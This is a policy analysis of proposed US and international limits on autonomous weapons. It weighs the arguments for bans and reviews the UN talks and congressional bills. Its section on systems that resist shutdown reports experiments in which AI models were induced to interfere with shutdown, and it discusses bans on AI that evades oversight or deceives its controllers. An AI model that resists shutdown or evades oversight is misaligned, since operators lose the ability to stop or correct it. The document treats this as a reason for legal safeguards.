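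Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would work best if that person also had the power to refuse to field the weapon. A court might still hesitate to jail an official for a failure nobody foresaw, but losing a job or pension would be a realistic penalty.

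Even if Sparrow is right, his argument covers very few current weapons. He says that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. He objects to machines that form and revise goals in ways their makers can't foresee. For simpler weapons, the responsibility argument mainly supports rules about who signs the approval and what records the military keeps.

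### The dignity argument

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote a report on autonomous weapons for the United Nations Human Rights Council. Heyns asked whether these weapons would still be wrong if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives overall. The argument against them is roughly this:

1. It is wrong to kill people unless a human being has deliberated about taking their lives.
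2. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, no human being has done that.
3. Saving lives overall can't make up for this wrong.

The argument applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Heyns pointed out that people let machines help call the lines in sports but don't let them decide court cases, and that legal systems generally avoid trying defendants who aren't present. He treated the question as an "overriding consideration" because, if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no amount of accuracy can justify it.

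One reply is that artillery crews don't deliberate about individuals either. They fire at a map reference and kill whoever is there, perhaps a cook or a soldier who was about to desert. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also argued against autonomous weapons, based on the respect that fighters owe their enemies. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the same journal, called the moral difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory".

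This argument depends largely on what counts as deliberating about someone's death. If a commander must consider each victim individually, the argument also rules out artillery, most bombing and torpedoes. If it is enough to decide to kill whichever enemy soldiers are in a certain place, a commander who sends an autonomous drone there has also deliberated.

Defenders of the dignity argument could reply that an autonomous weapon singles people out in a way that a shell doesn't. A drone, for example, picks out one man because his outline and walk match a pattern. Many people find that more disturbing, but it's harder to show that it's worse. Suppose ten soldiers are in a trench and two are trying to surrender. A barrage would kill all ten, while a drone that could recognize surrender would kill eight. A rule that forbids the drone but allows the barrage would result in two more deaths, and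 it's hard to see how it respects the dignity of those two men.

A better version of the argument is about mercy. Heyns noted that soldiers sometimes do better than the law of war requires. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote that he once didn't shoot an enemy soldier because the man was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, and a machine that followed the law perfectly would have fired. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) likewise argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do.

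Soldiers also commit murder, torture and rape, and Heyns acknowledged that robots would not do so of their own accord. A soldier can show mercy only to somebody he can see, so replacing a rifleman with a machine removes a chance for mercy that barely exists when the machine replaces a cruise missile.

On Heyns's reasoning, a drone that targets tanks also seems just as wrong as one that targets people, because destroying a tank usually kills its crew, and nobody has deliberated about them either. Yet supporters of a ban often want to forbid weapons that target people and allow those that target military equipment.

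Some advocates appeal to public opinion instead. Under the Martens Clause, an old rule in the law of war, people keep the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. In 2018 Human Rights Watch cited the condemnation of these weapons by many governments, scientists and religious leaders as evidence of that conscience. Widespread revulsion is a reason for Congress to take the issue seriously, but it may fade as people grow used to the weapons.

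### The reliability argument

The reliability argument is simpler, and Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is partly of this kind:

1. A military shouldn't use a weapon that hits the wrong targets more often than the realistic alternative.
2. Autonomous weapons do this now, at least in some jobs.
3. They will go on doing it for as long as the ban lasts.

The second premise is plausible for a drone looking for fighters in a town, where even accurate software would flag mostly civilians. It is much less plausible for a gun that shoots down missiles.

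It's hard to predict how long today's error rates will last. At a military law symposium in May 2025, according to Jack, none of the technical experts would say how accurate autonomous weapons should be even 10 to 15 years later. AI has improved very quickly since then, so a ban based on today's error rates could soon be out of date. But AI that gets better at recognizing ordinary images won't necessarily get better at finding launchers that an enemy has hidden under nets.

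Reliability also depends on how people use a weapon. Jack reports that researchers were studying a "dial" that would let commanders choose between more false alarms and more missed targets. A commander near a city could protect civilians by accepting more missed targets, but one who was losing a battle might accept more false alarms, and the error rate in the test report would no longer apply.

The best-known argument against prohibition comes from Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist. Simpson and Müller summarize it as the view that using these weapons is justified if fewer people die than when humans fight. Machines don't panic or want revenge. A soldier who sees an unknown figure in a doorway may shoot out of fear, while a robot can go closer and wait until someone fires at it. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a robot's use of force within the law of war.

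Human judgment can be poor. In 1994 two US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* uses this case to argue that people under time pressure often fail to weigh all the evidence, and that machines could in theory do better. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by a program called Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10%. A machine might not need to be very good to match a person who has only 20 seconds to decide.

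However, an ethical governor relies on the same sensors as the rest of the robot. If the camera mistakes a shovel for a rifle, the governor will treat an unarmed man as armed, even though it applies its rules correctly. A robot can wait for the enemy to shoot first because nobody is inside it, but so can a remote-controlled robot whose targets are chosen by a person.

**The US paper of March 2018.** The same problem affects the US government's main statement of the case for autonomy, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which it submitted to the Geneva talks. The paper describes five ways in which the technology could protect civilians:

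- Weapons can destroy or disarm themselves when they are no longer needed.
- AI can search hours of drone video for signs that civilians are nearby.
- Software can estimate a strike's effects in minutes, where planners once took hours or days.
- Weapons that find and track targets automatically can hit them more accurately, so they need smaller warheads and fewer shots. During the Vietnam War, hundreds of US sorties failed to destroy the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years, until a handful of laser-guided bombs succeeded.
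- Robots and automatic defenses can give troops under attack more time, so they don't have to fire back immediately. For instance, a microphone system called Boomerang locates the source of gunfire in less than a second.

These are real benefits, but most of them don't require a weapon that selects its own targets. A person chose the bridge as a target, and Boomerang doesn't fire at anything. The clearest exceptions are the land-based Phalanx and the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions to find and hit individual armored vehicles. A ban that exempted missile defenses would still allow nearly everything on the list.

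The government's better argument is that autonomy could produce "entirely new capabilities" that a country may never discover if it bans the technology. It concluded that governments should encourage such innovation and not try to "stigmatize or ban" it. This is a good reason to allow research. It would be a better reason to allow fielding if the government accepted a duty to use the new capabilities. But it said in 2017 that militaries aren't necessarily obliged to use the smart weapons they have, even though those weapons may spare civilians.

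Arkin's argument also depends on the number of attacks, not just the error rate. Suppose human crews carry out 1,000 attacks and hit the wrong target in 4% of them, making 40 mistakes. Machines with half that error rate would make 60 mistakes if they were cheap enough to use in 3,000 attacks. Heyns similarly argued that if each war kills fewer people but governments fight more wars, total deaths could still rise.

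### The strategic argument

The last argument concerns the effects of these weapons on relations between countries:

1. Autonomous weapons make accidental wars more likely and spread easily to dangerous groups.
2. A ban would substantially reduce these dangers.
3. The reduction would be worth more than the military advantages that the country gave up.

Autonomous weapons might start a battle by accident. For example, American and Chinese drone boats might be shadowing each other in a strait when one swerves to avoid a fishing boat. The other classifies the movement as an attack and fires, and nearby drones on both sides join in. Officers might learn of the battle only after it has ended. Lawfare quotes a warning from technology companies that these weapons could allow war at "timescales faster than humans can comprehend".

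However, leaders can often stop an accident from becoming a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned US surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate. Losing machines may therefore be less provocative than losing sailors. The drone boats are most dangerous if both sides have also automated their responses, because nobody would have time to call them off.

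Heyns also worried that governments would go to war more readily if they risked only machines. The same worry applies to remote-controlled drones and cruise missiles, so banning autonomous weapons wouldn't remove it.

Proliferation is a more distinctive problem because software is easy to copy. A militia that steals a target-recognition program can put it on thousands of cheap drones without training any pilots. But much of the technology is civilian. The Congressional Research Service said in 2016 that this is partly why opponents of a ban consider it ineffective. A ban could still keep tested military versions off the market, which would probably slow a militia more than it would slow China.

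**Competition.** Senior US officials have said that the country may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that once one country had weapons that worked without supervision, others would have a powerful reason to want them. US diplomats have also argued in Geneva that fixed standards could put the military at a disadvantage against enemies that ignore them.

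A ban by Congress wouldn't bind China or Russia, which is a serious objection to it. But the United States doesn't need to match every Chinese weapon with one of the same kind. Jammers and human-supervised guns, which a ban could allow, may be its best defense against a swarm of autonomous drones. Giving up autonomous weapons that could hunt mobile missile launchers deep inside enemy territory would be a greater loss, because the United States has few good substitutes for these weapons.

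**Jamming and speed.** Some semi-autonomous drones can also keep following a chosen target after jamming cuts their link, which weakens jamming as an argument for autonomy. Under a ban, the military would lose the ability to search for new targets without a link. Speed is a good argument for automatic ship defenses, and Sparrow expected air combat to become too fast for people as well. It's a poor argument for autonomous attacks on parked trucks, because a truck will usually still be there if a person takes 30 seconds to decide.

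**Verification.** A ban would be hard to verify because a software change could turn a legal drone into an illegal one. Inspectors could count missile silos from satellites, but they would need to read a drone's code to know whether it could select targets on its own, and no military wants to show its code to an enemy. Investigators might recover a drone after an attack and work out what it did, which would at least make large-scale cheating risky.

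Supporters of a ban reply that critics raised similar objections to banning blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions before countries agreed to ban them. Lasers are the most encouraging case, because countries banned them before any army depended on them. Simpson and Müller likewise argue that it's easier to give up a weapon before people get used to having it. The landmine treaty is less encouraging now than when they wrote in 2015, because several eastern European countries have since moved to leave it. Jack takes this as evidence that countries can put military usefulness ahead of humanitarian limits.

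Verification is mainly a problem for treaties, because Congress could enforce a domestic ban fairly well by sending auditors to inspect American drones. But a domestic ban would do little to prevent an accidental war with a country that kept its own autonomous weapons. The risk of accidental war is therefore a stronger argument for a treaty, or for restraint that depends on what rivals do, than for a ban by Congress alone.

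A treaty has wide support, but not from some of the countries that matter most. A campaign group counts 130 countries in favor of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). At the November conference in Geneva, governments agreed to start drafting rules but didn't decide whether they would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

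### Permanent bans, pauses and partial bans

| Argument | Which weapons it covers | Would better technology answer it? | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Those whose possible strikes nobody can judge at launch | Only partly, because situations still change after launch | Permanent limits on targets, time and area |
| Responsibility | Future weapons that act in ways nobody can foresee | No, greater autonomy makes it stronger | A permanent ban on those weapons, unless somebody can fairly accept responsibility |
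| Dignity | Those that kill people | No | A permanent ban |
| Reliability | Those that make too many mistakes in their intended use | Yes | A pause |
| Strategic | Those that could start or widen a conflict, or spread easily | Only partly, because reliable weapons can also escalate a conflict | A treaty, or limits that depend on rivals |

None of these is a good argument against every autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles kills nobody if it works properly, and the captain can judge the situation before switching it on. The arguments are much stronger against weapons that select individual people to attack. The legal and reliability arguments apply to these weapons, as does the dignity argument for those who accept it. Many advocates of prohibition have therefore concentrated on them, most recently in the ICRC's blog article *Machines should not make life and death decisions*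 (December 3, 2026).

Supporters of a ban may disagree about when to lift it. Suppose Congress banned people-hunting drones, and ten years later a drone made half as many mistakes as trained soldiers. Members who voted for the ban because drones were unreliable should be willing to reconsider, but those who voted for it because of dignity should not. Those who relied on the legal argument would want to know whether a commander could judge the drone's attacks in advance. Congress should therefore record its reasons for a ban, so that a later Congress knows what evidence would justify lifting it.

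If Congress chose a pause instead of a ban, it would have to let researchers keep building and testing prototypes. Otherwise nobody could collect the evidence needed to end the pause, and it would become permanent by accident. But each successful prototype would make the weapon easier to field quickly in a crisis, so a pause would be less secure than a ban that also covered development.

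## Which categories could be prohibited

The best-known proposal, which the ICRC set out most recently in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC wants governments to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that "target humans directly". It would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. These rules would ban a drone that hunts soldiers, but a ship's gun that shoots down missiles would stay legal, and so could a drone that hunts tanks.

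In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). In 2023 they had asked governments to agree on rules by 2026.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal that most others support.

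On November 21, a UN arms conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The countries opposed to the mandate included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that the existing law of war is enough. Members instead gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text, and will decide afterward whether it should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them.

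The experts already have a draft that combines prohibitions with regulations, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments in September to adopt it or something stronger. The ban on unpredictable weapons may be the harder of the ICRC's two proposed bans to keep. At a meeting before the group's March session, some participants complained that the text no longer included previously agreed language on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks.

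### What members of Congress have proposed

Congress can ban weapons for US forces without waiting for a treaty. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, has introduced the broadest proposed ban, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Under her bill, the Pentagon could not "develop, procure, field, or employ an autonomous weapon system" unless an exception on a short list applied or Congress approved the specific system.

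The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would allow autonomous weapons but require certain design features, and it would prohibit some uses of AI. An amendment from Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, would bar the Pentagon from spending money on several kinds of AI system.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 is milder. It would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This mostly turns the Pentagon's existing standard into law rather than banning a category of weapons. If the Pentagon decided that a people-hunting drone allowed enough human judgment, the clause probably wouldn't prohibit the drone. The draft is based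 largely on a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary norms and faster deployment, so it would probably resist most of the broader bans. Arms Control Today notes that the House committee's version also defers more to the Pentagon.

Each of the six categories below begins with a possible clause in italics. These clauses are illustrations and don't come from any bill.

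### Decisions to launch nuclear weapons

*No computer system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon, or launch one without an order from a person with the legal authority to give it.*

The main reason to ban autonomous nuclear launch is that a single mistake could kill millions of people and start a war that nobody could stop. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. A computer with authority to retaliate might have had only the satellite data to act on.

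A ban on autonomous nuclear launches has had some support from both parties. In 2023 three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, joined Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, in proposing to bar federal money for nuclear launches by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Their bill didn't pass. The Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and in 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The defense law for fiscal year 2025 included a similar statement of policy.

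A later president could abandon a promise, so the Senate committee's text would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee's Republican majority accepted the prohibition in the base text of the bill.

A ban on launching nuclear weapons automatically would affect no known US weapon and would weaken the US military very little. The United States can retaliate later on a person's order because an enemy would struggle to find its missile submarines. The argument for an automatic system is that it would deter an enemy from trying to kill the president and everyone else who could order a response. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose.

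The hardest case is warning software. Suppose a program reports a 97% chance that an attack is under way, and the president has eight minutes to respond. The president would formally make the decision but have little way to check the program's answer. Schiff's bill tries to address this by forbidding the use of AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". A clearer rule would require trained people to assess any warning, using at least two independent types of sensor, before it reaches the president.

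Gillibrand's bill would also ban using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", a ban the Senate committee left out. Nuclear planners have used computers for decades to match warheads to targets, and the bill uses a legal definition of AI that covers a lot of software. Planners could reasonably object that the bill might ban tools that only sort options for them. A narrower rule would let software propose targets but require a person to examine and approve each one.

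Foushee's wording is much riskier than the Senate committee's clause, which is about the decision to launch. Her amendment would bar money for any system that enables the "autonomous or semiautonomous deployment, delivery, release, or use" of a nuclear weapon. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a cruise missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a person is semi-autonomous, so the amendment, read literally, might defund the country's nuclear cruise missiles, and perhaps its ballistic missiles too.

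### Weapons that select people as targets

*The armed forces may not field a weapon that can select and attack people, or that finds them by things they wear or carry, unless an operator has selected those people.*

Of the prohibitions that would restrict ordinary combat, a prohibition on this category has the strongest case, because whether an attack on a person is lawful can depend on facts that sensors can't reliably detect, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

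Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons that target people as part of its general prohibition. Its exceptions for defensive weapons, like the directive's exemptions, cover only "materiel" targets, not individuals. Schiff's bill has no separate ban on targeting people, and neither does the Senate committee's text, as far as published descriptions show.

No US weapon is publicly known to select people as targets by itself. An operator chooses the target for the Switchblade 300, a small loitering munition often used against soldiers. It would be banned only if it also had a mode in which it could choose targets itself.

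The ban would deprive the military of drones that could find soldiers without a link to an operator, which would be useful in a trench war with heavy jamming. But Russia and Ukraine already use drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which lets the operator keep watching despite the jamming. The need for speed is also a weaker argument for autonomy here than in missile defense, because a soldier running at five meters a second takes a minute to cover 300 meters, which usually gives a guard time to look.

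The ban has to cover things that people "wear or carry" because designers could otherwise avoid it by targeting rifles or phones. This wording also creates the hardest borderline case, a munition that homes in on the radio transmitter an enemy drone pilot is using. The transmitter is military equipment, like a radar, but the pilot is holding it, and the attack is meant to kill the pilot. The clause above would ban this weapon. The military could fairly object that enemy drone pilots are dangerous and that civilians don't normally transmit on military frequencies.

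Congress could allow weapons that home in on a military transmitter but ban target profiles based on bodies, clothes, movement or phones. A pilot using the transmitter could still be trying to surrender when the munition arrived, but civilians would be at much less risk.

Most proposals would permit a drone that targets tanks, but a rule that allowed any vehicle as a target would also cover motorcycles. Civilians ride motorcycles, and on a thermal camera much of a motorcycle's shape is its rider. The law should therefore limit target profiles to equipment that is military by design and exclude other vehicles, even if an enemy uses them.

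### Weapons that change themselves or can't be predicted

*No weapon may change its own target profile or rules of attack after approval, unless people have tested and approved the change.*

"Unpredictable" is too vague for a statute, because nobody can predict exactly what any weapon will do. The ICRC is especially worried about "non-deterministic AI", meaning software that can give different answers to the same input. But a ban on such software would miss some dangerous weapons, because software that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be hard to predict when a drone never sees exactly the same scene twice. It would also prohibit some safe weapons, even though testers can measure how often a slightly random program makes mistakes.

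Congress could define self-changing weapons much more precisely than weapons that are merely hard to predict. If a weapon rewrites its target profile in the field, its approved test results no longer apply. If 500 drones share what they learn, one drone's mistake could spread to the other 499 before anyone notices. For weapons that are merely hard to predict, a testing rule would work better than a ban. The Pentagon couldn't field one until testers had measured its error rate in the conditions where it would fight.

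This ban wouldn't affect any publicly known US weapon. It would still allow the frequent software updates that Hegseth wants, provided people tested each one. The ban would be a disadvantage if an enemy changed its camouflage overnight. A drone that learned by itself might adapt in an hour, while engineers might need several days to collect new images, retrain the software and test it. That delay could matter in a war, but a drone that adapted without tests might start attacking the wrong vehicles.

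Some old weapons also adjust themselves. A missile's radar seeker may raise its detection threshold over a rough sea, because waves reflect radar signals, and this changes which objects it treats as targets. But the designers chose the method in advance, and testers can try it across the full range of settings. The law should permit such adjustments and forbid changes that take the weapon outside the tested range.

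A narrower version would freeze only the targeting software. A drone could still learn to fly with a damaged wing or find a clearer radio channel, but it couldn't change how it identifies a missile launcher.

### Weapons that search wide areas for long periods

*No autonomous weapon may search beyond the area or time for which its commander has current information about civilians, or for more than 30 minutes without a person's renewed approval.*

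The longer and farther a weapon searches, the less its commander's original judgment applies to the attack it eventually makes. This is a good reason to limit search time and distance, but the specific limits are hard to choose, because thirty minutes is short for a missile over the empty ocean and far too long for a drone over a market.

A limit on each weapon would also be easy to evade. A drone that flies at 100 miles an hour with a camera that covers a strip one mile wide can search 100 square miles in an hour. Fifty such drones could search 5,000 square miles, roughly the area of Connecticut, without any of them breaking a limit of 100 square miles. Or a unit could launch a fresh drone every 30 minutes and keep searching all day. The limit would have to apply to the whole attack, and each new launch would need a new judgment.

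In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a weapon like this, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk that could fly a search pattern if it didn't find its target where the crew expected. The Navy retired it in the 1990s without ever using it in combat.

Mines search a small area but can wait for months. Schiff's bill expressly exempts them. Gillibrand's bill borrows the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but has no such exemption, so it might ban Hammerhead, the Navy's planned anti-submarine mine. She may not have intended that, and Congress should decide openly whether to ban it. The case for allowing Hammerhead is fairly good in wartime waters with no neutral submarines, since few civilians travel underwater.

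This ban would sacrifice more military capability than any of the other five, because it would rule out most weapons that could hunt mobile missile launchers deep inside enemy territory.

Under Schiff's bill, any weapon that uses AI would have to finish its attacks within a designated time and area and against a designated set of targets, rather than within a fixed number of minutes. Existing weapons that failed the bill's design rules could not be used until the Pentagon fixed them.

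Schiff's bill would also bar uncrewed weapons that lose contact from attacking any class or type of target that an operator had not "previously selected". This may still let an operator select "missile launchers" as a type before launch, in which case the drone could lose contact and then attack any launcher it found. If Schiff wants to prevent that, the bill should say that selecting a type isn't enough.

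Congress would do better to set conditions on most of these weapons than to ban them. It could permit long searches only for large military equipment and only in areas where recent surveillance shows very little civilian traffic, and require the weapon to disarm itself when that surveillance becomes too old.

### Systems that resist being shut down

*No weapon may ignore, delay or disable a valid stop order that it has received from an authorized operator.*

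Foushee's amendment has the most detailed prohibition in this category. It would bar funding for an "advanced" AI system that could "resist shutdown, evade oversight mechanisms, or materially deceive those responsible for its control" without human authorization. An attempt at any of these would count even if it failed. The amendment also covers systems that could copy themselves or substantially improve their own abilities without permission.

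The case for banning weapons that can override their own stop button is that an operator who notices a mistake must be able to stop the weapon. A system that can override the button could probably defeat other safeguards too. No commander would want such a weapon, so a narrow ban would sacrifice almost no useful military capability.

But Foushee's wording is much broader than that, because it covers systems that could behave this way "through reasonably foreseeable use or modification". In experiments, researchers have already induced some commercial AI models to interfere with shutdown, and a determined user could probably modify most capable models to do the same. The amendment counts a system as advanced if its developers used more than about 10^23 calculations to train it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, exceeded that threshold. The Pentagon might therefore have to stop using most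 leading AI models, even for summarizing documents.

Foushee's clause in the amendment could cover an office chatbot, but much of the image-recognition software in small armed drones would fall outside it because that software takes far less computing power to train.

The Pentagon would certainly object to losing its chatbots. The Senate committee probably would too, because its bill directs the department to prepare for using AI agents "at scale and speed" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Foushee may be right that models with these abilities need strict controls throughout the department, but that is a much broader policy than a weapons ban.

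Ordinary weapons create a different difficulty because they can reject a real stop order without being designed to resist control. A well-designed drone should reject stop orders from an enemy who has broken into its radio channel, but it might also reject a real order if its operator's encryption key has expired. A statute should therefore define a valid order and require tests that include expired keys and damaged radios. Missiles without a radio link can't receive an order at all, so the limits on area and time are a better way to deal with them.

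A separate Senate bill from June 2026 (available on govinfo) would require "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when an enemy jams or deceives a weapon, if appropriate for its design. This requirement is sensible for a gun with a sailor standing beside it, but would be less useful for a drone, because jamming may cut the link the operator needs to take control. For drones, Congress could instead require a simple disarming circuit that the targeting software can't alter.

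### Armed autonomous systems inside the United States

*No federal agency may use an autonomous weapon against a person, or a vehicle with people in it, inside the United States.*

Inside the United States, the government usually deals with suspects, not enemy soldiers. Police officers may use deadly force only against a serious threat, and they have to judge what the person is doing at that moment. A weapon that attacked people who matched a profile would conflict with these basic rules. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 also generally keeps the Army out of law enforcement.

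Most of the 2026 proposals on domestic uses are about surveillance:

- The Senate committee would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law.
- Gillibrand would ban most uses of AI to track US persons, build files on them or give them threat scores.
- Schiff would forbid tracking anyone's location in the country without a warrant or other legal authority.
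- Foushee would bar money for surveillance that would require a warrant if the police did it.

Arms Control Today notes that the committee's protections are less specific than those in the Democrats' separate proposals, including a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. In the committee's text, "target" might cover an armed drone, but it could also mean choosing someone to investigate, so Congress should mention weapons explicitly.

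These proposals also apply mainly to the Pentagon. If Congress banned only the military from using armed autonomous drones, the Department of Homeland Security could still buy them. Schiff partly deals with this by applying his AI prohibitions to agencies that receive the Pentagon's data or systems, but a law covering all federal agencies would be simpler.

The ban would have little effect on current programs if it allowed defenses against drones and missiles. The difficult case is a gun that protects a base beside a city. The gun aims at a drone with nobody aboard, but its bullets or the falling wreckage could kill someone a mile away, and it might mistake a small private plane for a large drone. Schiff's bill would require extra review for base defenses whose engagement zone includes densely populated areas, to make sure they can distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

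That review is probably not enough for a gun in peacetime. A better rule would require a person to approve every shot over the United States except those at an incoming missile or rocket. Jammers and nets could work automatically, since they are less likely to kill anyone. Commanders might object that approval would be too slow against a large swarm, so Congress could allow automatic fire at specific bases during a declared emergency.

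### The exemption for missile defense

Gillibrand and Schiff both exempt some missile defenses. These defenses target missiles, which have nobody aboard. A missile flying just above the waves may appear over the horizon only 15 miles from a ship. At 600 miles an hour, it would arrive in 90 seconds, and at a supersonic 1,800 miles an hour, it would arrive in 30. If ten arrive together, a crew can't examine each one.

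That reasoning applies to missiles in flight. It doesn't apply to everything that militaries call defense, and both bills have trouble separating the two.

Gillibrand keeps the directive's exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles. But her definition of a materiel target includes military aircraft and vessels, so a gun could automatically attack a crewed fighter. Her separate exemption for "interception of surface-to-air missiles" is also odd, because surface-to-air missiles are normally fired at aircraft. Read literally, it doesn't cover ballistic missiles aimed at a city, so a national missile defense might not be exempt if it were too large to count as "local defense".

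Schiff's exemption is narrower in principle. It applies only if there is too little time for a person to authorize each shot and if the operation doesn't have "death or serious bodily harm to any person as a reasonably foreseeable consequence". The second condition would exclude automatic fire at crewed aircraft. It might also exclude Patriot's automatic mode in crowded airspace, since the shootdowns of 2003 make it foreseeable that the system could hit a friendly jet. This seems right, because automatic fire is most dangerous in those cases.

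Schiff's wording also has problems. The exemption covers systems employed "exclusively" against incoming munitions, but Patriot and Aegis can also shoot at aircraft. The next item on the list is "unmanned aircraft systems", by which he presumably meant defenses against drones, but the text could be read as exempting the drones themselves.

A tighter exemption might say this:

*An autonomous weapon may attack a munition or uncrewed vehicle that is already approaching a defended place, if nobody has time to approve each shot. A person must switch on this mode for a limited period and be able to stop it.*

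This wording would exclude crewed aircraft, so a person would have to approve shots at them. There is often time for that, because a jet flying at 600 miles an hour takes ten minutes to cover 100 miles. A jet flying very low might be detected much later, and the military would have to accept some additional risk. The wording would also exclude attacks on launchers. Otherwise the Pentagon could argue that a drone hunting missile launchers 500 miles away was defending a base, since destroying a launcher prevents an attack.

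Space-based interceptors would be the hardest case. The planned Golden Dome missile defense includes weapons in orbit that would hit enemy missiles during their first few minutes of flight, before anyone could be sure where the missiles were going. A civilian rocket looks similar at that stage and might have astronauts aboard. These interceptors wouldn't fit the exemption above and shouldn't get one automatically. Congress could write separate rules for them, such as requiring a senior officer to turn on the automatic mode only during a crisis and to check for announced space launches.

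The exemption can stay fairly narrow if Congress defines it by what the weapon targets. If the law exempts "defensive systems" instead, a contractor could describe almost any weapon as defensive.

### Ranking the categories

The ranking below puts bans highest if they are strongly justified and Congress could write them without accidentally prohibiting useful weapons.

| Rank | Category | Strength of the case | Ease of definition | Main difficulty |
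|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Very strong | Easy | Software that misleads the person who decides |
| 2 | Autonomous weapons used against people inside the United States | Very strong | Fairly easy | Guns that defend bases near cities |
| 3 | Weapons that select people as targets | Strong | Moderate | Objects and signals that stand in for a person |
| 4 | Weapons that change their own targeting after approval | Strong | Moderate | Adjustments that designers planned and tested |
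| 5 | Systems that resist shutdown | Strong for weapons, less clear for all military AI | Easy for weapons, hard for general AI models | What a model could do after somebody modifies it |
| 6 | Weapons that search wide areas for long periods | Moderate, and depends on the place | Hard | Limits that suit both an empty ocean and a town |

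## How Congress could put limits into law

Congress could impose the same limit through several kinds of law, which differ in who decides whether a weapon complies and how easily the Pentagon could avoid the limit. The launcher-hunting drone described earlier, which searches a district for two hours with no radio link, is a useful test case.

### Six legal tools

**A duty of human oversight** requires people to keep a role in the use of force. It can cover weapons not yet invented, and it allows different rules for a ship's gun and a drone. But the Pentagon would decide what counted as oversight, and it could argue that a colonel who approved a drone's search area had already provided it. Congress could make that argument harder by listing decisions that a person must make, such as choosing each target or confirming that the reconnaissance is less than an hour old.

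**Certification before fielding** means the military can't field a weapon until a named official certifies that it meets certain requirements. Congress then knows whom to question if the weapon fails. The military could avoid the rule by sending a weapon to war as a prototype. Commanders can have good reasons to do this. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force used two radar planes that were still in development, and they proved very useful. The law should therefore cover any weapon used in combat, including prototypes.

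**A funding bar** forbids spending money on a named activity or weapon. Auditors can check compliance by tracing spending. Officials who knowingly break the bar can in theory go to prison under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutors have apparently never charged anyone under it. The bar should cover buying and using the weapon as well as developing it, because the Army could develop target-recognition software under the budget for an unarmed scout and later load it onto an armed drone, or a manufacturer could develop the software with its own money. A bar in a yearly spending law normally expires with that year's money.

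**An outright ban** covers weapons paid for from any budget and stays in force until Congress repeals it. Congress can add criminal penalties, as it did for biological weapons. Manufacturers would look for designs just outside the definition. For example, a drone that attacks only after a soldier taps "attack" is semi-autonomous, even if the soldier has two seconds to look at the picture.

**A temporary ban** ends on a set date unless Congress renews it. Members who are unsure about a weapon can more easily vote for a temporary ban than a permanent one, and Congress has to look at the evidence again when it decides whether to renew. But the Army could store 5,000 finished drones during the ban and issue them the day after it expired.

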